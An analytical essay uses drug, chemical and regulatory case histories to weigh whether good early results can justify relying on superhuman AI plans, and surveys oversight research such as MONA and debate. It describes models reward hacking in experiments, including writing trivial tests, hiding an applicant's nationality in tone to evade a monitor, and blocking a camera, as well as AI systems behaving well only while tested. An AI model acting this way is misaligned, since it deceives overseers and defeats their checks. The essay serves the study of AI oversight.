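Even with modern surveillance, some harms take decades to establish. Depo-Provera is a contraceptive that women receive by injection every three months. It contains medroxyprogesterone acetate, a synthetic version of the hormone progesterone. It has been sold in the United States since 1992, according to the law firm PMKM's *Pfizer Updates Depo-Provera Warning Labels Following Brain Tumor Reports*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA adds brain tumor warning to Depo-Provera label* reports that one in four sexually active American women have used it.

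The tumour is meningioma, which grows in the lining of the brain. It is usually benign, but it can press on the brain and damage sight. Many meningiomas have receptors for progesterone, so there was a plausible mechanism. More than 1,000 women have sued the manufacturer, Pfizer, and their lawsuit cites studies from as early as the 1980s that linked progesterone to the tumour.

*Progestogen use and the risk of intracranial meningioma* (2026), a systematic review, describes how slowly the evidence on medroxyprogesterone arrived. A 2012 study found no increased risk, but it grouped all drugs of its type together and covered only women taking hormones after the menopause. Researchers first suggested a link with medroxyprogesterone specifically in 2023. In 2024 an American study found that women who had used the injection had 1.68 times the usual odds of a meningioma, and 2.5 times after more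 than three years of use. It found no increase with the tablets.

Other estimates are higher. French researchers found more than a fivefold risk, according to *A Matched Case-Control Study Examining the Association Between Exposure to Depot Medroxyprogesterone*. The Swedish study *Hormonal contraceptives and the risk of meningioma* also found fivefold odds, and estimated two extra cases a year for every 10,000 women exposed. In an American study summarised in *Exogenous Hormones and Their Clinical Implications for the Development and Growth of Meningioma Tumours* (2026), the risk was 2.4 times as high, or about one extra case for every 1,152 users. None of these studies assigned the injection at random, so other differences between the women may explain some of the increase. But a real effect is likely, though its size is uncertain, because researchers in three countries found a link and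 the risk rose with longer use.

The Swedish figures imply roughly 0.5 cases a year per 10,000 women without the injection and 2.5 with it. A one-year trial would need about 59,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, according to the usual formula for comparing two groups.

Pfizer says it learned of the possible link in 2023, according to Black Belt News Network's *FDA Adds Brain Tumor Warning to Depo-Provera Birth Control Shot*. Early in 2024 it asked the FDA to let it add a warning, but the agency refused because existing studies did not clearly support one for every product containing the drug. That reason was fair, given the results for tablets, but the refusal also left the injection without a warning. Pfizer submitted a revised request in June 2025, and the FDA approved it on 12 December, according to Epocrates' *FDA adds brain tumor warning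 to Depo‑Provera label* (2025). Canada and Europe had already changed their labels, according to Legal Examiner's *Depo-Provera Label Change Highlights Risks and Ongoing Brain Tumor Lawsuits*. In June 2026 Pfizer and the women in the combined federal lawsuits reached an agreement, as Bolado (2026) reported in *Pfizer Agrees To Deal To End Depo-Provera MDL*.

Because the warning appears in an ordinary section of the label rather than in a box, it would count as a safety event under the rules that Downing and Doernberg used only if the FDA also issued a safety communication. Those rules could therefore exclude a warning about a drug that millions of women have used, but include a boxed warning that concerns a few thousand patients whose doctors already knew the risk.

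### Alarms that turned out to be false

Regulators can also act against a danger that does not exist. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reviewed 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Four met its definition, which required that authorities had acted on a suspected risk and that later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the risk was not real. Hansen and Tickner presented the results again for the European Environment Agency.

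- In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it does not do so in people.
- The FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and was slow to allow other irradiated foods, which later reviews found safe to eat.
- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a crop disease caused another disastrous harvest. The disease came back but did much less damage.
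- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread.

The swine flu programme did the most harm. It began after twelve soldiers fell ill and one died from a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The disease struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, including six deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, but the committee never properly discussed this.

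Hansen and Tickner judged about a third of the 88 alarms to be real risks, such as acid rain, and another third to be unresolved. Most of the rest involved no regulation, too narrow a view of the risk, or a trade-off between two risks. They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms, and that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the 2007 review classified many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. If he is right, some of the "real" risks and some of the unresolved ones may be false alarms. The definition also excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, because no government restricted the vaccine. That scare was still a false alarm in the ordinary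 sense, since many British parents refused the vaccine.

The 88 cases came mostly from a few books and articles by people complaining about false alarms, so four out of 88 is the share of complaints that Hansen and Tickner upheld. It doesn't measure how often precautionary rules were mistaken. Calculating that rate would require a list of all such rules, just as calculating the rate of missed harms requires a list of all tested products. Mistaken bans are also hard to discover, because people stop producing evidence about a product once they stop using it.

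Drug warnings can be false alarms too. The smoking-cessation drugs Chantix and Zyban carried boxed warnings about psychiatric side effects. According to Racoosin (2025), an FDA-required study found that serious psychiatric events were about equally common in every treatment group, even among people with a history of psychiatric illness. Both drugs also helped more people stop smoking than a placebo did. The FDA removed the boxed warnings, but by then some smokers had presumably avoided the drugs and kept smoking. A study that counts boxed warnings would record this episode as a late harm.

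### What waiting costs

When a useful product arrives late, the people it would have saved are as hard to identify as the children who lost a few IQ points to lead. In the flu pandemic of 1957, Americans had received only about a quarter of the available vaccine doses before the major outbreaks began, and about 70,000 people died. The delay was in delivery rather than testing, but it had the same effect on people still waiting. Hansen and Tickner also cite an estimate that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year by preventing food poisoning. Better hygiene could also have prevented some of that illness, so the figure probably exaggerates the cost of holding irradiation back.

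A longer review improves safety only if someone uses the extra time to learn something new about the drug. Downing and colleagues found that drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many later safety events as other drugs. They suggest that some companies had submitted clearer evidence, which would allow a quick review and make a later surprise less likely.

Suppose a new heart drug would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, but has a 2 percent chance of a hidden harm that would kill 20,000 people before anyone noticed. Another year of testing would catch half of such harms. On average, waiting would prevent 0.02 × 0.5 × 20,000 = 200 deaths but allow about 2,000 that the drug would have prevented, so it is better to release the drug now. For a sleeping pill with the same hidden risk, waiting would also prevent 200 deaths, but the only harm from the delay is that some people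 would sleep badly for another year, so it is better to wait. If the heart drug's hidden harm could kill 400,000 people, waiting would prevent 4,000 deaths and would be better for that drug too. The chance of harm is 2 percent in all three cases, so knowing it exactly is not enough to decide whether to wait.

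## The argument from these cases to superhuman AI plans

A regulator can use the records of hundreds of earlier drugs to estimate the chance that a new one will cause late harm. Nobody has such records for superhuman plans, which are plans made by AI systems that would work for reasons human experts cannot fully follow. Several writers on AI safety argue that people could not make up for the missing records by trying such a plan and watching its near-term results, meaning the effects they can observe before they must decide whether to rely on it.

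### Where the argument comes from

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people want), argues that AI is most dangerous where that cycle breaks down. In one of his examples, he asks a future language model to design a fusion generator simple enough to build in his garage. The generator works, so he puts the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but his request didn't call for that information. Running the generator for another ten years would not have revealed the danger, because nothing goes wrong until somebody modifies it.

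His historical example is leaded gasoline, and he says that only a large test lasting decades would have revealed its harm. He is right about the scale, but decades seems too long. Needleman found the IQ loss in schoolchildren, so researchers could have detected it within several years of the children's birth if they had tested intelligence and had a comparison group with much less lead. The 1925 investigators mainly lacked the right subjects and endpoints.

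Wentworth also quotes a passage from *What failure looks like* by Paul Christiano (2019), another alignment researcher. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because nobody can quickly observe whether he decided well. Christiano lists similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime and actually preventing crime. He expects powerful AI systems to become very good at the measurable half of each pair, until success on that half no longer tracks success on the other. A police force might then reduce complaints by suppressing them. In the comments, Christiano adds that videos of the results could still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the real problem would involve facts too complicated for people to understand.

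Human institutions also pursue what they can measure, and did so long before AI. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* therefore reads Christiano as assuming that the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine learning than for people. The four products cannot support that assumption because humans designed and tested all of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is the most pessimistic. His 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI appears on the website of MIRI, the research institute where he works. He argues that nobody can tell by inspecting an AI system's output whether its consequences will be good, because they depend on a world that humans only partly understand. He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air came out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics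 they didn't know. They could still confirm the benefit by switching it on and feeling the cold air. But if the machine used CFCs, they could not learn from that test that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

### Why a plan is harder to check than a proof

Some work by a superhuman AI would be easy to check. Each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a fairly simple computer program can check the whole proof, even if no human could have found it. The check can be completed the day the proof arrives, and the theorem will still be true twenty years later. If an AI system proves that a program sorts any list correctly, the user doesn't need to know how the system found the proof or whether the system is trustworthy.

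Even then, the user has to state what to prove. *W13 Review*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, states, "You can only verify what you have specified." A proof that a program sorts every list correctly doesn't rule out that it also sends a copy of each list to a stranger. Someone who writes a specification can leave out a harm just as easily as someone who chooses the endpoints of a drug trial.

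Suppose an AI system proposes a reform of a country's pensions. Spending falls in the first year, as promised. But it will become clear only over the next 30 years whether people can afford to retire, which will depend on wages, births and how people change their saving. A plan to prevent dementia by treating healthy 50-year-olds has the same difficulty. Doctors could measure a protein in the blood within months, but would have to wait decades to see who developed dementia. An AI system might prove that either plan works in a mathematical model, but people would still have to judge whether the model resembles the real economy or the human body closely enough.

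### The premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Near-term results show only some of a plan's effects.
2. Serious harm can be among the effects they do not show.
3. People need to understand how a plan works in order to choose what else to measure.
4. People lack that understanding of a superhuman plan.
5. Choosing plans by their near-term results favours plans that do well early by putting harm off.

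Therefore good near-term results do not justify relying on a superhuman plan.

Early results can miss serious harm, as they did with all four products. But the same is true of every new product, and if that were a sufficient reason for refusing to rely on something, nobody could have introduced vaccines or electric light. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 reply to Wentworth, makes a similar objection. It asks whether plenty of fields make progress despite equally nasty problems. Wentworth answers in the comments that they mostly don't. He says fields advance where enough customers can recognise a bad product, and elsewhere tend to stall or only appear to advance. That is too sweeping, because atmospheric scientists worked out what spray cans did to the ozone layer even though no customer could have noticed it.

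A better reply is that somebody usually understands an ordinary invention well enough to ask sensible questions about it. That helps to distinguish superhuman plans from most innovations, but not all. Doctors have prescribed many drugs for years without knowing how they worked, and few new drugs have had to leave the American market for safety reasons. Doctors could rely on a long record of other drugs, which showed roughly what kinds of harm to expect and how often. People could in principle build a similar record for superhuman plans. If they had followed 500 plans for 20 years, they could estimate the risk of the next one without understanding any of them. But no such record would exist for the first few plans, and it might not apply to plans by a newer and more capable system.

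### Finding a harm without understanding its cause

People do not always need to understand a plan to know what to measure. The British Antarctic Survey was measuring ozone for weather research when it found the damage from CFCs. The Boston doctors saw the first DES daughters with cancer while treating patients. In both cases, people noticed something abnormal before anyone could explain it.

These discoveries suggest that broad, routine observation can partly replace understanding. But the observers already knew what was normal, they were partly lucky, and they found the harm only after it had begun. Molina and Rowland, by contrast, understood the chemistry, so they could warn of the danger before anyone had reported the ozone hole.

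A more careful version of the premise is that people who do not understand a plan have to rely on broad monitoring and luck, so they will tend to find its harms late. This weaker premise still supports the conclusion for plans whose harms must be found early.

### Could experts have foreseen the four harms?

Another objection is that the four products are the wrong evidence, because experts had warned about some of them and the people in charge didn't listen. On this view, the failures were institutional and the remedy is to heed warnings. The table sorts the products by whether people could have discovered the harm from what was known when the products came into use.

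| Product | Could existing knowledge have revealed the harm? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1956 | Yes, through a known kind of animal study in a suitable species | Nobody gave the drug to pregnant animals |
| DES in pregnancy, 1947 | Partly. Breeding the daughters of treated mice could have shown reduced fertility, but hardly a rare cancer in young women | Researchers did not follow the offspring, and doctors discounted early warnings from animals |
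| Leaded gasoline, 1923 | Partly. Experts knew that lead dust poisons people slowly, but not that small amounts lower children's IQ | The industry demanded proof of harm and then paid for most of the research |
| CFCs, 1930 | No. Chemists worked out how CFCs destroy ozone only in the 1970s | Nobody knew enough to ask the question |

Hindsight probably makes these harms look more foreseeable than they were. A pharmacologist in 1956 had no particular reason to choose rabbits, and thalidomide might well have passed a study in rats. Experts also issue warnings that turn out to be wrong, and nobody in 1925 could be certain that the warnings about lead were correct.

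Even so, the objection is strong, because only one of the four products, CFCs, clearly fits the claim that the best experts of the day could not have foreseen the harm. DES also became an institutional failure, at the latest when doctors kept prescribing it after the 1953 trial.

Defenders of the argument can reply that institutions with this record would also be in charge of AI plans. Christiano makes a similar point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to Yudkowsky. He writes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they will not be forced to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

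The other reply is that every useful warning came from someone who understood part of the mechanism. Alice Hamilton could warn about leaded gasoline because she had spent years studying lead poisoning in factories. If no human expert understands a plan well enough to give such a warning, even an institution that would heed every warning may receive none. This is a serious point, but it depends entirely on humans lacking that understanding, and the four cases offer little evidence that they will.

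Writers sometimes use one case to support both replies. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers to see the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its owner, OceanGate, answered doubts about the carbon-fibre hull by pointing to its monitoring sensors. In January 2018 the company's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, objected that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. The company made several more dives without trouble before the hull imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard.

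The supplement concludes that measurements are useless to people who have no theory for interpreting them. That describes OceanGate after the bang, but Lochridge and a group of outside experts had understood the danger well enough to warn the company five years before the *Titan* imploded. The case is much more like leaded gasoline than CFCs, and it is better evidence that companies ignore warnings than that nobody can give them.

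### Whether checking is easier than inventing

The premise that humans lack the necessary understanding is partly true by definition, because a plan that experts could fully follow would not count as superhuman. The argument's strength depends on how many useful AI plans would be superhuman in this sense, and how much people could check without fully following them.

Yudkowsky expects nearly all the important plans of a superhuman AI to be beyond human checking. He argues that an AI system whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than humans in that area. This doesn't follow, because many students can understand a proof they could never have found, and a patient can follow a surgeon's reasons for an operation. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident that AI systems will know many things humans don't. They might instead know much the same things slightly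 better, or just think faster, and they might do science in a way that human scientists would recognise.

Christiano also argues that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Factoring is an example. As John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains, it is practically impossible to recover two 1,000-digit primes from their product alone. But checking a proposed answer takes a split second. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, formalises a related common belief about software, that finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements that someone else has proposed.

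But factoring is a favourable example, because a proposed answer contains everything the checker needs. Suppose someone hands over only the product and claims that it has exactly two prime factors. Making such a number takes one multiplication, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm the claim without the factors. How hard a claim is to check therefore depends partly on what comes with it. For a pension reform, nobody knows what an AI system could supply to make its plan similarly easy to check.

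Wentworth disagrees with Christiano even about everyday goods. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says he believes that if he thoroughly researched his keyboard, carpet, refrigerator or other belongings, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects that alignment research delegated to AI systems would likewise have important flaws that nobody knows to look for.

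He offers this as his impression, not as a survey result, and admits that testing it would be costly. One reader replies below the essay that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever design choices he had not appreciated. Another commenter describes a harder case, in which a company can afford to launch its product only once, and the product works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. The product fails, and the worker who built one small component cannot tell, even afterwards, whether he did his job properly. Investigators might have the same difficulty working out which parts of a long plan had failed if its effects depend on many decisions by many people.

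Christiano and Wentworth can both be largely right, because checking a plan can be much easier than inventing it and still be too hard. A refrigerator is far easier to judge than to build, but it may still have a flaw that its owner never finds. If human experts would need 10,000 years to invent a plan, and checking it is 100 times faster, they would still need a century to check it. Christiano's experience of research may also make checking look easier than it is, because researchers remember the mistakes they caught and don't know about the ones they missed. However cleverly people check a plan, they also can't observe effects that haven't happened yet.

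A second AI system might reduce the work. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, writes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but can much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real if another model points to it. This is plausible, and it would work for many flaws in a plan too. But confirming the flaws a model reports doesn't show that it found all of them.

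### How early success can select for deferred harm

So far the argument has been that a harmful plan can happen to pass an early test. The selection premise is that the test may also favour such plans, because putting off harm is one way to produce good early results. A factory manager who stops maintaining the machines will report higher profits this year than one who keeps up the repairs.

Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 plans, and 50 of them (5 percent) do well early by deferring serious harm. If 60 percent of those 50 pass an early test, compared with 20 percent of the other 950, then 30 harmful plans and 190 others pass. The harmful plans now make up about 14 percent of the 220 that passed. A plan picked at random from those 220 is almost three times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random from all 1,000.

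A second test with the same bias makes this worse. With the same pass rates, 18 harmful plans and 38 others would pass both tests, raising the harmful share to 32 percent. After a third test it would be 59 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each plan's results in different tests are independent. It also assumes that deferring harm makes a plan much more likely to pass, which may not be true. If harmful plans passed only as often as the others, their share would stay at 5 percent.

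CFCs provide some historical support for this premise. The lack of reactivity that made them safe to breathe also let them reach the ozone layer, so choosing the least reactive gas tended to select for the property that caused the damage. Leaded gasoline fits much less well, because the lead's ability to stop engine knock had nothing to do with its effect on children.

The effect is likely to be stronger when people use test results to reward or train whoever produces the plans. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers soon stop their programs from reporting errors, so the programs fail silently. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the executive, because the scheme rewards hidden problems as well as solved ones. Wentworth thinks that training AI systems on human approval works the same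 way, and a small-scale version of this appeared in the experiment with chatbots in an online shop. He is less convincing when he calls such training uniquely terrible, because it also solves many real problems, and the balance between hidden and solved problems could vary a good deal.

Unlike a chemical, an AI system that writes a plan might be able to tell that it is being tested. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes, gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Regulators could test those cars on real roads, but Karnofsky points out that nobody can safely test how an AI system behaves when it has a real chance to take power from humans. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*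 compares this to making a man mock dictator of his town to see whether he would abuse power over a country. He knows that the townspeople can still punish him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI system that wanted people to adopt a harmful plan could choose one whose early results looked good. This would make the selection problem much worse, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, because an honest system can also overlook a harm.

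### Mistakes that people can find and reverse

Thalidomide's makers eventually withdrew it, and governments took lead out of gasoline and phased out CFCs. Correcting these mistakes after they caused harm worked tolerably well for humanity as a whole, though it did little for those already harmed. It worked because the harm left people able to notice and respond to it. For example, chemists could still measure CFCs however much ozone had disappeared. An argument for trying superhuman plans and correcting mistakes in the same way would depend on people keeping that ability.

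Wentworth worries about harms that weaken this ability. Lead made people less intelligent, and he imagines something that lowers intelligence much further over decades without anyone noticing, though he doesn't think that particular story is likely. In Christiano's version, people gradually lose control to systems that manipulate them more and more skilfully, and there is no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

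The researcher Carl Shulman doubts that such a halfway state would last. In his exchange with Christiano, he argues that people who had fairly trustworthy AI systems would use them to build better ones and undo most of the damage. If people had already lost the power to do so, he argues, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Despite his scenario, Christiano says his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

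Yudkowsky's main concern is that some mistakes would leave nobody to correct them. He accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, but says they have to succeed on the "first critical try" with a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Christiano agrees, but objects that Yudkowsky moves from this to the claim that nobody can learn anything useful about alignment beforehand. Christiano argues that researchers can study small-scale failures and improve their methods, much as engineers do. Yudkowsky had already argued that some problems will not appear until systems become dangerous. Both points apply to plans. A small trial of a pension reform could reveal mistakes in the paperwork and show how people respond to a new rule, but it couldn't show what happens to wages and prices when the whole country adopts it.

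How well trial and error works is therefore a matter of degree. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* tries to put numbers on this for one task, gradually making a fairly obedient human-level AI system safer. It guesses that a sudden jump in ability would ruin the attempt with 25 percent probability, deception with 50 percent and confusion about the goal with 70 percent. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

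0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.11

or about 11 percent. The essay calls this thinking out loud, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the same circumstances tended to cause all three failures, the chance of success could be as high as 30 percent with the same individual guesses. Either figure is low, but neither means that the attempt is certain to fail, which is what the essay takes Wentworth to believe.

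### Could the AI system foresee the harm?

An AI that can invent a superhuman plan might also predict the plan's side effects better than humans can. Grünenthal's researchers did not think to test thalidomide in pregnant rabbits, but a superhuman pharmacologist might have. In Wentworth's own example, asking the language model was enough to find out that the generator could become a bomb.

This is a good reason to expect fewer accidental harms from a more capable system. But it helps only if the system reports what it foresees, and if people can tell a true warning from a false one. Wentworth argues that people who lack the background knowledge could not judge between two AI systems that gave opposite accounts of the same plan. A capable system could also be wrong. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* points out that Newton's laws predicted a very wide range of things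 very well, with only small anomalies such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but would fail badly for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The scientists who predicted ozone loss in the 1970s made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when they left polar clouds out of their models.

If people had strong grounds to trust an AI system's honesty and foresight, they could reasonably rely on its plan. Their reason would be their trust in the system, and good results in the first year would add little to it. The objection therefore offers a way to justify relying on a superhuman plan, but it does not show that near-term results can justify relying on one.

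### Proving little and proving nothing

Wentworth sometimes goes further and treats early results as worthless. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* compares testing an AI system to testing whether a student understands algebra. A correct answer to 23x − 8 = −x is weak evidence, because the student might have cheated or memorised a trick. Harder questions, an essay on the principles and an exam with the teacher out of the room would each add some evidence. Wentworth replies that trying to learn about one thing by measuring another almost never works in practice. He says people misunderstand the connection so badly that they are as likely to change their minds in the wrong direction as in the right one, so they should ignore the measurement.

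Ignoring an early measurement is sometimes better than using it. Doctors would have done better to ignore the extra heartbeats that encainide and flecainide suppressed. But early data gave a good forecast for the Riverside job programme, and a rule of ignoring all early measurements would have discarded that information. However, the Riverside programme was a familiar kind of treatment, and a superhuman plan might not be.

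A result is no evidence either way only if harmful and harmless plans are equally likely to produce it. In the earlier example, 5 percent of plans were harmful and 20 percent of the harmless ones passed. If 10 percent of the harmful plans passed, a pass would lower the chance of harm from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. If 20 percent passed, the chance would stay at 5 percent, and if 60 percent passed, it would rise to 14 percent. People who don't understand a plan may not know which of these rates is closest to the truth, so they can't be sure whether a good result should reassure or worry them.

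Bad early results are much easier to interpret than good ones. If a plan to reduce hospital waiting times makes them longer in the first month and patients begin to die, people have good reason to stop it, whatever its author says about the long term. Good early results can still rule out many harms that would have appeared by then.

Whether weak evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a plan is certain to bring its benefit and has a 14 percent chance of a hidden harm. It is worth adopting on average only if the harm would be less than about seven times the benefit. A new timetable for a city's traffic lights would probably meet that condition, because the city could restore the old one within a day. A plan to release a microbe that spreads by itself and absorbs carbon dioxide would be very unlikely to meet it, even after several years of excellent results.

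## Checks that do not wait for the outcome

Nobody could recall a self-spreading microbe after releasing it, so people would have to judge a plan to release one before they saw its effects. Researchers have proposed several checks that work this early, but most can find a delayed harm only if a person or AI system thinks of it first.

### Judging the reasoning and its source

Process evaluation means judging a plan by its reasoning and mechanism before its results are in. For a pension reform, economists would check the arithmetic, question the forecasts of wages and births, and ask what happens if people save less than expected. The FDA's reviewers partly did this with thalidomide. Before they knew of any deformed children, they questioned whether animals absorbed the drug.

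Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can evaluate the output by trying to follow the physics, or evaluate the process by looking into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. On this definition, an AI system's explanation of its plan is part of the output. Evaluating the process means asking how the system was trained and how reliable its earlier work was.

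The two kinds of evidence depend on each other. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he probably couldn't invent such a good story. A superintelligent Bob could invent it easily, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A convincing explanation from a superhuman planner has the same weakness unless people have separate reasons to think the planner is honest.

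Carlsmith suggests getting such grounds by studying how a system's behaviour carries over to harder work. If people can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train the system on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. Success would be some evidence that it can also handle difficulty 3. He notes that this fails if the system is deliberately manipulating the evidence. The method also gives little protection against honest ignorance. Anyone who investigated CFC-12 in 1930, for example, would have found competent chemists, careful tests and correct conclusions about fire and poisoning.

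### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves in advance

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding it for what it does. The system can learn to earn rewards in ways its designers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is especially hard to spot when it takes several steps, because an early step can look harmless and lead to the reward only later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method to remove the incentive for such plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

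reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA favours the action with the highest

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The system can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why those steps would help.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, each designed to allow a particular kind of cheating. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The overseer, another model, scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer. For example, if every test of a program for recognising isosceles triangles uses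 an isosceles triangle, a program that always answers "true" will pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

In the second task, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The monitor did not detect this. The MONA model did not learn to do it, and scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

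The third task was a simple simulation in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and eventually pushed both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The reward that MONA gave up in these tasks came from cheating, so nothing of value was lost. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to perform worse in other tasks, because a system trained this way will also fail to learn excellent strategies that its overseers can't recognise. Their example is a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, made against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. It trains systems to propose fewer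 superhuman plans, so it largely avoids the problem of checking them. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think people can still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

The protection also disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the overseer let a fixed copy of the model finish the job and based its approval on the resulting decision. The model in training went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Methods such as RLHS, which base ratings on simulated outcomes, can carry a similar risk. Simulated outcomes can expose a single piece of flattering advice, but rewarding them can also teach a system to plan ways to evade the judge's checks.

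MONA cannot prevent cheating within a single step, and a 30-year pension reform that an AI system delivers in one document counts as a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Even then, the overseer will approve a step if nobody foresees its delayed harm.

### AI systems that criticise each other

If people can't find the flaws in a plan, another AI system might point them out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. One AI system, the critic, claims that a function gives a wrong result. The other defends the function by citing a software library's documentation, and the critic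 replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is in use.

A dishonest debater can defeat this method by breaking an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the faulty one, even if both debaters know that one exists. Such "obfuscated arguments" turned up in earlier experiments. To deal with them, the new version gives the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a probability that it thinks is too high or too low, say which, and defend that view by breaking down the smaller claim. This continues until a human can judge what is left. A prover that cannot find the flaw in its own argument cannot show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable, so it loses.

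Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average without much more computation than the prover. A 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The proof assumes that human answers to the smallest questions are correct, and the method will reject some true arguments. Suppose a plan works only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each is 99.9 percent likely, the plan has a 90 percent chance of working, but if each is 99 percent likely, the chance is 37 percent. Few people could tell 99.9 percent from 99 percent, so as a precaution the method rejects arguments that depend on such small differences. It would probably reject many long plans for an economy.

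Recent experiments have tested simpler kinds of debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. The share choosing the correct claim rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate between two copies of a strong AI model, and the accuracy of a vote weighted by people's confidence rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong claim half the time, made no clear difference. Debate helped, but a single judge was still not very reliable, since guessing would have been right half the time.

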